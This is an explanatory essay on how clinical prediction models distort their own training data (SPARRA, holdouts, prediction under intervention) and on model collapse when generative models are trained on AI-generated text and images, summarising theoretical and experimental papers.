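Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, so their survival falls from 40% to 20%. The gap in survival between the two groups widens from 20 points to 40, which makes survivors easier to identify. The model's AUC therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.71, even though fewer patients survive.

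A rising AUC can be good or bad, depending on whom doctors treated before they had the model. The table gives van Amsterdam and colleagues' results for a simplified setting with two kinds of patient, in which doctors had treated either everyone or no one.

| Patients treated under the model | Treated before | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk only | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
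| Low-risk only | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk only | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk only | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Another common check is calibration, or whether predicted risks match observed rates. The first version predicted that 30% of the 1,000 patients would fall ill, but only 15% did. It would fail this check because its use had prevented 150 illnesses. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for the same setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions, because either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference.

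These results come from theory and simulations, not from patients, and their simplified setting leaves out doctors who already tailored treatment to each patient. But the simulations produced harmful models whose AUCs rose, even with treatment effects of ordinary size. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European medicines regulators for guidance that focuses on monitoring predictive performance.

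The AUC can also fail to reflect the effects of repeated retraining. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study of intensive-care data in which repeated updates could raise the false-alarm rate while the AUC looked stable. Retraining on the full history worked better than updating with recent data alone. This may be because the model has influenced older records less, though those records are also more out of date.

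### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Scotland's health service has faced this problem with SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission), a score that predicts the risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year for most people in Scotland. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and offer extra care to those at high risk. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13.

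*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4 of the tool, built from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Of the 50,000 people each version ranked as most at risk, version 4's group included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than version 3's. But GPs could see version 3 scores during those years. If a risk factor led to high scores and GPs kept some of those patients out of hospital, the factor would look less dangerous in the data used to train version 4. Replacing version 3 with version 4 could then divert care from the people who had benefited from it.

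Liley and colleagues could not measure how large this effect was, because version 3 was available throughout Scotland and left no comparison group. This also makes it harder to compare the two versions. When a GP acts on a high version 3 score and prevents an admission, version 3 appears to have been wrong, while version 4, trained on similar cases, predicts a lower risk. Some of version 4's apparent advantage may therefore come from admissions that version 3 helped prevent.

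Ideally, GPs would act on the version 3 score before looking at version 4. Since that is impractical, Liley and colleagues proposed giving GPs whichever score is higher. The 1,000 patients with scores of 30% and 15% would be given the 30% score, so their treatment would continue. The proposal slightly reduces measured accuracy, although version 3 also influenced the records used to measure it. According to the developers' undated web page, Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, version 4 will soon replace version 3. The page does not mention using the higher score, so it is unclear whether the health service adopted the idea.

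Taking the higher score also doesn't give version 5 clean training data, because the records would reflect the effects of both earlier versions. Scotland may be able to delay that update, because Liley and colleagues found that a test model trained on data up to May 2014 showed no significant decline in performance when they applied it at dates up to May 2017.

### Holdouts and their size

A health service can get clean data for the next update by creating a holdout, a randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors receive no scores for them. Doctors treat these patients as they would if the model didn't exist, and developers train the next version only on these patients' records. If 100 of the 1,000 patients were in a holdout, about 30 of them would fall ill, and the new version would correctly predict a risk of 30%.

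A larger holdout produces a more accurate model but leaves more people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here N is the total number of people and n the number in the holdout. The average cost per person, which could be the rate of illness, is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n people. As n grows, k₂ falls, but by less and less. If it follows the curve c + a/n, where c is the cost with a perfectly trained score and a measures how much small samples hurt, the total is lowest when

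n = √(aN / (k₁ − c))

A population four times as large then needs a holdout only twice as large.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, two ways of estimating the best holdout size gave 10,271 and 13,313, or about 3% of pregnancies. The expected number of cases was nearly the same for both (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They advise erring on the large side, because expected harm can rise faster when a holdout is too small than when it is too large. They had to use synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size, so the figures are illustrative.

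They also prove that, as the population grows, the cost of a well-designed holdout strategy grows more slowly than that of naive updating or never updating. The proof assumes that risks drift over time and that less accurate scores lead to worse outcomes.

A holdout works only if its patients receive the care they would have had without the model. Doctors who see scores for other patients may learn which risk factors matter and apply that knowledge to the holdout. Assigning whole practices to the holdout would reduce this spillover. Past scores can also affect the holdout, since a patient who enters it this year may still be taking a drug that a doctor prescribed because of last year's score. And if doctors have lost skill by relying on scores, the holdout measures current unaided care rather than care as it was before the model.

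### Withholding a useful score

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines the objection that a holdout sacrifices some patients' interests for the benefit of others. Researchers can defend a drug trial by saying that nobody yet knows whether the new drug is better. That defence fails for a holdout, because a hospital that doubted the score's value would have no reason to use it for anyone.

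Their main reply is that the alternatives also harm patients. If everyone gets a score and developers update it naively, the whole population eventually gets a worse score, and high-risk patients may miss treatment. If developers never update it, its accuracy declines as conditions change. Patients in the holdout can still receive any treatment, and their doctors can still assess their risk in the usual way.

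The reply is more convincing for SPARRA, where an emergency admission may be months away and the score is one of many things a GP considers. It is much weaker for the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Missing a case could kill a patient, and Chislett and colleagues reject a holdout for this model even if patients consent. But an inaccurate sepsis score is also more dangerous than an inaccurate SPARRA score. Chislett and colleagues expect that, in general, the more harmful it is to withhold a score, the more harmful an inaccurate one is.

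Asking for consent respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other people, and a model trained on them may be less accurate for groups that seldom volunteer. Choosing whole practices at random gives patients at the same practice the same care, but makes care depend on where people live. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout without consent may be justifiable when the predicted outcome poses no immediate serious danger. They warn that such a holdout could damage trust in the health service, and want patients and clinicians to have a say. Some of them helped develop both SPARRA and the holdout method.

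### Cluster trials and predictions for a stated treatment

Hospitals also need to know whether using a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which doctors, wards or hospitals use the model, then compare how all their patients fare. Such a trial would have shown that the radiotherapy policy was harmful, because fewer patients would have survived where doctors followed it. A random holdout can also work if it is large enough to show a difference in outcomes.

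Balcarcel and colleagues point out that cluster trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Some hospitals instead compare patients before and after a model's introduction. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) used this design for 6,217 patients at two emergency departments in San Diego between January 2021 and April 2023. Anything else that changed over those 28 months, such as the course of the pandemic, could affect the comparison.

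Developers can also make a model predict the outcome of a stated treatment, an approach called prediction under intervention. For the 1,000 patients, such a model would give a risk of 30% without treatment and 15% with it. Retraining would not confuse the two, because the 150 illnesses among treated patients would count only towards the second figure. In the ECMO example, the model would estimate survival with ECMO, which doctors need to know when deciding whether to offer it.

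This approach requires data from randomised trials, or records of who received which treatment and of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Chislett and colleagues say that most British healthcare settings lack the systems to record treatments this way. If doctors treat everyone in a group, even perfect records will have no untreated patients from that group for comparison. The 30% figure would then have to come from old records, or from a trial that withheld the treatment, not just the score.

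## How training on model output degrades a model

Models that generate text or images can create a feedback loop like the one in hospital records. Their output goes online, where developers collect it along with human work and train the next model on both. This can cause model collapse, which researchers define in several incompatible ways.

How much a model degrades depends heavily on what developers do with older data. In the "replace" regime, they discard all earlier data at each generation, while in the "accumulate" regime they add the new data to what they already have. The damage is easiest to calculate under "replace", where each model learns only from the output of the one before.

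### How rare items disappear

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 items, and one kind of item has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance that the sample contains none of them is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its sample exactly would then give this kind of item a probability of zero. Under replace, it cannot reappear in any later generation. If 500 kinds of item were each this rare, about 184 of them would be missing from the first sample.

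Items that survive the first round can still be lost later. An item that appears once in the sample faces the same 37% risk in the next round, and one that appears twice faces a risk of about 14%. Since a lost item can't return, the chance that a rare item has disappeared rises from 37% after one round to about 53% after two and 84% after ten. An item ten times as common will almost certainly be in the first sample, but still has an 18% chance of disappearing within ten rounds.

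*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that one kind of item eventually fills the whole sample if the sample size is fixed and each model learns its sample perfectly. The chance that a particular kind does so equals its original probability, so the item in the example is lost in 99.9% of cases.

Overall variety declines much more slowly. The chance that two randomly chosen items differ, one measure of variety, falls on average by 1 part in 1,000 each round and takes about 693 rounds to halve. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare items early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

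### A bell curve that narrows

The same thing happens to a model of a continuous quantity, such as height. Suppose we draw n values from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². We fit a new bell curve to them, using their average as its mean and their average squared distance from that average as its variance. We then draw n new values from the fitted curve and repeat.

The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean. Its expected value is σ² × (n − 1)/n. Each round multiplies it by the same factor, so after t rounds

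expected variance = σ² × ((n − 1)/n)^t

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round and halves in about 69 rounds.

Meanwhile the mean wanders. Each new average misses the previous one by a random amount, and nothing pulls it back towards μ. Adding up these steps gives

expected squared distance of the mean from μ = σ² × [1 − ((n − 1)/n)^t]

After 69 rounds, the variance of the mean is about half of σ², so the mean is typically about 0.7 of the original standard deviation from where it started. This variance and the expected variance of the model's output always add up to σ². As the output becomes less varied, its mean becomes harder to predict, until the model produces a single value over and over.

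Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n when calculating a variance, which removes the downward bias. Shumailov and colleagues use this version in their theorem, which assumes a fixed sample size and original data with nonzero variance. The expected variance then stays at σ² in every round, but they prove that the actual variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. This is possible because the changes multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. With n = 100, the variance in a typical run halves in about 68 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up.

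With the divisor n − 1, the expected squared distance of the mean from μ after t generations is tσ²/n, which grows without limit, whereas with the divisor n it never exceeds σ². The curve narrows to a point either way, but a 1% difference in the divisor determines whether the expected error stays bounded. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise reports that the error diverges when every generation has the same sample size.

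Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proves that collapse occurs in these simple settings unless developers keep the old data or the amount of data grows fast enough. For example, if successive samples contain 100, 200, 300 and so on, the expected variance still falls slowly to zero, but if they contain 100, 400, 900 and so on, it levels off at about 98% of the original.

### Three sources of error and an early experiment

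Both calculations involve only sampling error, which arises because every sample is finite. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent the data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. Training may also fail to find the best fit the model could represent. Unlike sampling error, neither disappears with unlimited data. A more flexible model can represent the data better, but it can also fit more of the noise in its sample.

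All three can occur in a language model. Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue each passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) for another 64, trained a fresh copy of OPT-125m on the results, and repeated the process for several generations.

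The researchers measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained without any of the original articles scored worse than 34, but still much better than the untrained copy. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

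In a well-known example, researchers gave successive generations of a model a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first model wrote a muddled but relevant account of church architecture, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers suspected that repetition was causing the decline, but when they discouraged it, perplexity roughly doubled.

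The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations and so leaves out unusual wording even before sampling error removes any. This made the experiment harsher than one that used random sampling. The experiment is evidence that collapse can happen in a language model, but not of how fast it would happen when people choose what to publish and developers choose what to collect.

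### Replacing data and accumulating it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They extended earlier work on linear regression, which predicts a label y from d numerical features x:

y = x · w + noise

The first model estimates the weights w from T real examples. It then produces labels for the same features, with fresh random noise added, and the next model learns from those. The theorem assumes that the noise has the same variance σ² each time, that the features are independent and equally variable, and that T is at least d + 2. The expected test error after n rounds, leaving out the noise that no model could predict, is

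replace: [σ²d / (T − d − 1)] × n

accumulate: [σ²d / (T − d − 1)] × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The part in square brackets is the error of the first model, trained only on real data. Under replace, each round adds that same amount of error again. Under accumulate, the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the training data, so its noise moves the estimated weights by 1/i as much. Its contribution to the squared error is therefore multiplied by 1/i², and the sum of these factors never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

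Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone could explain the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a regime in which the data grows just as fast but all comes from the latest model. The error grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which is slower than in the replace regime but still has no upper limit.

| Rounds | Replace | Growing, all synthetic | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
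| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Unbounded | Unbounded | 1.64 |

The table gives errors as multiples of the first model's error. Keeping the original data accounts for the difference between the last two columns.

Experiments with language models followed the same pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Test error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. The error rose faster when a setting made the models choose likely words more often, which supports the concern about beam search. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the "real" stories. The original data in this kind of experiment only has to be a fixed standard and doesn't have to be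 written by people.

Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Error still rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The generated faces continued to vary in major features but no longer in details such as glasses. Keeping the first sample also can't restore a rare item that the sample missed.

### Why 1% of synthetic data can limit a model

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to conflict with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result. It finds that collapse can occur even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic. Both papers study linear regression, but in *Strong Model Collapse* the model trains only once, on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The synthetic labels come from slightly wrong weights, w + δ instead of the true weights w, and the model can't distinguish them from real labels.

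Suppose a share p of the data is synthetic and the features are distributed alike in both parts. With a great deal of data, the model settles on an average of the two sets of weights:

(1 − p) × w + p × (w + δ) = w + pδ

If a fraction p of the training data is synthetic, the weights are wrong by pδ, where δ is the error with synthetic data alone. The squared error is therefore p² times what it would be with only synthetic data, which is a ten-thousandth when p = 1% and a quarter when p = 50%. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't reduce this error.

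"Collapse" here means that the error stops falling as the dataset grows, even if it stops at a very low level. With 1% synthetic data, this limit matters only to a developer who would otherwise reduce the error below that ten-thousandth. It matters much more at 50%. Giving synthetic examples less weight helps, but the limit disappears only if their total weight shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

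Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the gap δ between synthetic and real labels stays the same regardless of the amount of data. In the accumulating loop, the synthetic labels come from a model trained on a first sample of T real examples. As T grows, that model becomes more accurate and δ shrinks. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the quality of the synthetic data.

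Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models can degrade more when the synthetic data is poor. Once a model has about as many parameters as training examples, making it even larger may reduce the damage but doesn't remove it. These results come from simplified networks in which only the last layer is trained, though experiments with GPT-2 and small image networks supported them.

### When accumulation fails

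Linear regression is an unusually well-behaved model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, ask which other models accumulation protects. They start with n real examples, add n examples from the latest model each round, and fit every new model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the pooled data most probable. After T rounds of training, only 1/T of the data is real.

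They prove that the error in the parameters stays roughly proportional to 1/√n for any number of rounds, provided that n is large enough. The required n grows slowly with the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million raises it less than 16-fold.

The proof needs three kinds of assumption. First, different parameters must give different distributions, and every model must assign nonzero probability to the same set of outputs. Second, near the true parameters, small changes in the parameters must change these probabilities smoothly and by a limited amount. Third, the data must carry information about every direction in which the parameters can change.

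Without such assumptions, accumulation can fail quickly. For any sample size, Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of distributions in which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though half of its data is real. They also show that another family can be constructed in which the model always collapses eventually and a larger sample delays the collapse by an arbitrarily small amount. Maximum likelihood works in both families when all the data is real, so a method that works on real data can still fail when models are trained partly on the output of earlier models.

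The constructions are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy the assumptions, at least approximately. Language models do give every possible word some probability, but the requirement about information is more doubtful, because large networks usually have many parameters that can change together with almost no effect on the output.

### How much new real data is enough

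These accumulating loops receive no real data after the first round, whereas people keep writing. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) works out how much new real data is enough to avoid collapse when nobody can separate it from the synthetic data. The paper returns to the bell curve and starts with a real sample. Each round adds a batch of real and synthetic data, and the model learns from everything collected so far.

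If the model's mean is wrong, the synthetic items in the next batch centre on that wrong mean, while the real ones centre on the true mean. If the batch makes up a share s of the enlarged pool, and a share r of the batch is real, adding it multiplies the expected error by 1 − rs. Over repeated rounds, the original error shrinks to zero only if the sum of the products rs is infinite. Turgeman and Tirer prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the mean, the variance and the whole fitted distribution to converge to the truth.

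If all batches are the same size, each new batch makes up a smaller part of the pool than the one before it, and s is roughly 1/t in round t. The share of real data can then shrink towards zero, but only slowly.

| Real share of the batch in round t | Round 100 | Round 10,000 | Round 1,000,000 | Reaches the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | No |
| 1/ln(t + 2) | 22% | 11% | 7% | Yes |
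| Constant | 1% | 1% | 1% | Yes |

Any constant share of real data above zero is enough to bring the error toward zero, although this may take impossibly long. If r is the real share of each new batch and N is the size of the pool, the original error in the mean shrinks in proportion to N^(−r), so its square shrinks as N^(−2r). The squared error from ordinary sampling noise shrinks as 1/N. The slower of the two determines the overall rate, and they are equal when r is one half. If more than half of each batch is real, synthetic data makes the model less accurate but doesn't change how fast it improves as the pool grows. If only 10% is real, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data. At 1%, it takes about 10^15 times as much.

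The error can also rise before it falls. In a simulation that started with 20 real examples and added 10 new ones per round, the error first rose by 25% when a tenth of each batch was real. Detecting synthetic items would help most in such cases. For a pool of a million items with 5–10% of each new batch real, discarding every synthetic item would increase the pool's effective sample size (the amount of real data that would give the same accuracy) about 1,000-fold.

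Turgeman and Tirer's proof covers only data that follows a bell curve, which the model can represent exactly, so the only error comes from sampling. They also trained an image generator on small photographs. When every round included some real data, its images always stayed better than those from the first round, but they eventually stopped improving if most of the data was synthetic. The theory doesn't predict this plateau. It also assumes that the true distribution never changes. Human language does change, partly because people pick up words from chatbots, so an accumulated pool of text would go out of date even if people had written all of it.

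*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from a geometric analysis that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and it cites evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion is not enough. Both papers' findings could hold for a developer who trains a few dozen generations, since 1% real data brings almost no improvement over that many generations.

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, when each round of training uses fresh real data and the latest model's output but no data from earlier rounds. If a share r of the data is fresh, an error made m rounds ago shrinks to (1 − r)^(2m) of its original size. Old errors therefore shrink to a quarter of their size each round when half the data is fresh, but take three or four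 rounds to halve when only a tenth is fresh.

But every round can add new errors. If these never fall below some minimum, the model never matches the true distribution, however much fresh data it gets. If they shrink fast enough that their total is finite, the gap between the model and the true distribution stays bounded. The analysis assumes that errors in each round are small, and its formula holds only up to constant factors. In a simulation, the output became more spread out over 20 rounds with 10% fresh data, unlike the narrowing bell curve, but remained stable with 90%.

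### Models that learn from one another

Web text comes from many models, and each may learn from the others. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw such a system as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. A stable source is one that never changes, such as a supply of real data or a model trained only once, on real data.

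Suppose models A, B and C learn only from one another. Without a stable source of data, their errors grow each round, as they do when new model output replaces the previous training data. Model D learns 99% from real data and 1% from C. Its weights are wrong by about 1% of C's error, so its squared error is about a ten-thousandth of C's. But C's error keeps growing, so D's does too. If C's squared error grows by one unit a round, its contribution to D's squared error reaches one unit after 10,000 rounds.

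In Wu and colleagues' theorem, a model collapses exactly when it learns, directly or through others, from a model that no stable source reaches. A model can therefore learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if every chain of sources is stable enough. But adding a single link can make a whole network collapse if it causes the network's stable source to learn from models trained on its output.

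The theorem for linear regression assumes that each source supplies at least a fixed share of a model's data, that the amount of data per round grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and that models discard their earlier data each round. With 1% contamination, the predicted collapse may also take too many rounds to matter.

### What counts as collapse

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings of "model collapse" in earlier papers: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of earlier models' quirks. Others have since appeared; for example, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines whether labels from earlier models can make an automatic selection step drop relevant variables before the final model is trained.

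Whether a loop counts as a collapse can depend on the definition. The table applies four definitions to the simplest accumulating loops, which add no new real data after the first round.

| Definition of collapse | Does the loop collapse? |
|---|---|
| Error grows without limit (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | No, it stays below 1.64 times the first model's error |
| Variety almost disappears (Shumailov and colleagues' late collapse) | No, expected variance stays above 98% of the original with 100 real examples |
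| The model never converges to the truth (Turgeman and Tirer) | Yes |
| Error becomes infinitely larger than with the same amount of real data (Wu and colleagues) | Yes, if the loop never ends |

The last row can look very different from the first even though both describe the same numbers. Take a regression with 10 features and 1,000 examples per round. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the error is 1.63 times the first model's. But 100,000 real examples would have cut it to about a hundredth of the first model's, so it is about 165 times what real data would have achieved. (Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because each old batch becomes an ever smaller share of the pool.)

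General statements about collapse often leave out the conditions under which they hold. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it, and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. The first statement is true when each round's data replaces the last and the sample size stays fixed, but not if the samples grow fast enough. The second is true if collapse means that error stops falling at some level, which may be very low. The third is true of a closed loop, where nothing can restore a lost item. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, training can still converge to the truth after a thousand rounds of adding purely synthetic data, as long as every later batch includes a constant share of real data.

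## What model collapse research shows about real training data

Most proofs about model collapse concern simple models in closed loops. Companies that train language models on the web keep their old data, filter what they collect, and deliberately generate some of their synthetic data. These practices make total collapse unlikely, but they do less to protect rare facts and unusual kinds of writing.

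### The case against a catastrophe

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the most alarming predictions assume conditions that developers don't face. They reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. They think that as leading companies train new models, computing power and datasets grow (Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for its third), filters improve, and AI text is added to human text without replacing it. Under these conditions, they expect models' average error not to jump or grow without limit.

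They also calculated how long total collapse would take if each model exactly reproduced the frequencies in a sample of its predecessor's output. The expected number of generations before a single item fills the sample is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. They estimated the supply of public text at around a quadrillion tokens, so people could train trillions of models before noticing anything.

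The same calculation is less reassuring about rare items. An item expected once per sample has a 37% chance of being lost regardless of the sample's size, so a bigger sample only changes which items are rare enough to be at risk. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this and predict that models will lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how fast.

Their forecast also depends on how models behave when trained on a selection from the accumulated data, which is how developers usually train them. Theorists understand this case poorly. Error seemed to level off in experiments that imitated it, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it must.

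### What an average can hide

Most tests of collapse report average error over a large body of text. Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1% of that text and a model's error on it doubles. If nothing else changes, the average rises by 0.1%, too little to notice. The same could happen to a fact that only three websites mention, or to a language with a few thousand pages online. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that such losses often fall hardest on groups that are already marginalised.

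Training data in small languages is also harder to protect from AI text. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used misses most AI text in languages other than English, so a developer who used it to clean a non-English collection could leave most of the AI text in.

### Crawls from before and after ChatGPT

One way to look for damage from AI text is to train the same model on web pages from different dates. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which explains how the company built a training set of 15 trillion tokens, reports such a test. For each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, the company trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens, then compared benchmark scores across snapshots. Models trained on the most recent snapshots scored well, even though terms such as "delve" and "as a large language model" had become much more common in those snapshots. Hugging Face concluded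 that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm, but warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

The test could not have detected a small effect. Even among snapshots from before ChatGPT, some produced much worse models than others, and Hugging Face never found out why. There was also little AI text to detect when the company ran the test in 2024. Working backwards from Visokay and colleagues' estimates puts the share at about 7% of pages early that year. If error rises with the square of the synthetic share, as it does in the simplest mixture of real and synthetic data, a 7% share would cause about 1/200 of the error that purely synthetic data would.

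Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of three web collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They tested every model on text from every year and subtracted the error of the model trained on the test year. The difference in error grew with the distance between the training and test years, and it grew faster when the training text was older than the test text.

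A developer who avoids AI text by training only on old pages would therefore get a model that predicts current text less well. Much of the difference is unrelated to AI, because the web was already changing steadily before 2022. But some recent text comes from chatbots, so a model trained on recent pages also scores higher for predicting chatbots' phrasing. To find out which model better predicts what people write today, researchers would need recent text they know people wrote.

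### Training with a known share of synthetic text

Researchers avoid that problem when they add the synthetic text themselves. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A small language model produced the synthetic text by rephrasing real web pages, either in clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers, and by writing new textbook chapters from keywords.

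| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster in large training runs |
| All rephrased | No faster |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |
| All textbooks | Notably worse |

Rephrasing probably works better because the facts still come from a web page and the model only tidies the text. Part of the gain may also come from a weak baseline, since the web text in this study was an unfiltered crawl. Kang and colleagues ran one round of training, so they didn't test what happens when models train on the output of models that were themselves trained on synthetic text. They trained and tested only on English, and their main measure was average error.

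Other experiments found benefits from carefully made synthetic text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text beat a web-only baseline. The average benchmark score rose from 13.8 for the baseline to a peak of 16.8, with the best results at 60–80% synthetic. The web text in the mixtures came from a different collection than the baseline, which may explain some of the gain, but not why scores kept rising as the synthetic share grew from 10% to 60%. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that up to 32 rephrasings of each document made a small dataset as effective as one 1.48 times its size, and that more rephrasing added little.

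Poor synthetic text has the opposite effect. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes tests on very small language models, with 16 to 51 million parameters. Models trained with a fixed share of text from DistilGPT-2, a small and dated model, had higher error on real text throughout training than models trained only on real text, especially when that share was large.

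AI text on the open web probably varies in quality. Some pages are careful rewrites of human drafts, and others are filler that nobody read before publishing. Experiments with data designed for training show that text from a model can be good training material, but they don't show that the AI text a crawler happens to collect will be good enough.

### Why better models don't settle the question

Leading models kept improving through 2026, as METR's comparison of two Anthropic models showed, while AI text spread across the web. So contamination hasn't been bad enough to cancel out developers' improvements.

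AI-written text in training data could still have slowed models' improvement. Suppose more computing power and better methods would have cut a model's error by 30%, but contaminated data limited the cut to 25%. The developer would see a large improvement and no sign of the missing 5 percentage points. Measuring that loss would require a second model, built the same way from equally recent text that contained no AI writing.

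Progress in mathematics and programming is particularly weak evidence that web data is still sound. Developers can check proofs and run programs automatically, so they can produce as many problems as they like and train on the correct solutions. A model could get much better at both while losing knowledge of obscure subjects, such as the history of a small town.

### A closed loop of medical records

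Medicine depends heavily on rare cases, and some hospitals already use AI to draft their records. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what could happen if later models learn from those drafts. In their main experiment with images, a model wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. The next generation then trained on the same X-rays, paired only with those reports.

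At first, the model detected about 80% of important abnormalities. By the fourth generation, its sensitivity to pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) had fallen from 83% to nearly zero, and its sensitivity to three other conditions was below 10%. The share of reports that wrongly gave the all-clear to a patient with a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

The paper is inconsistent about some of these results. Its discussion section puts the fall in sensitivity at the third generation, not the fourth. One passage reports that detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, fell from 82% to 30%, but according to another, the last model found pneumothorax in 95% of all images and called 95% of them normal. The direction of the main result is clear, but the exact figures may not be reliable.

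The training regime was unrealistic because it used the strictest form of "replace", in which every human-written report disappears after the first round. In practice, hospitals keep old records, and doctors can correct a draft before it enters the file. He and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual. The underlying mechanism is more plausible. If an AI draft misses a small pneumothorax and a busy doctor signs it, a later model trained on that X-ray and report will learn to treat similar lungs as healthy.

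A second experiment mixed real reports into every generation, which is closer to hospital practice. It used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 5,000 chest X-ray reports per generation. The table gives perplexity on real reports after four generations. The first model, trained only on real data, had a perplexity of about 5.4.

| Share of real reports | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
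| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

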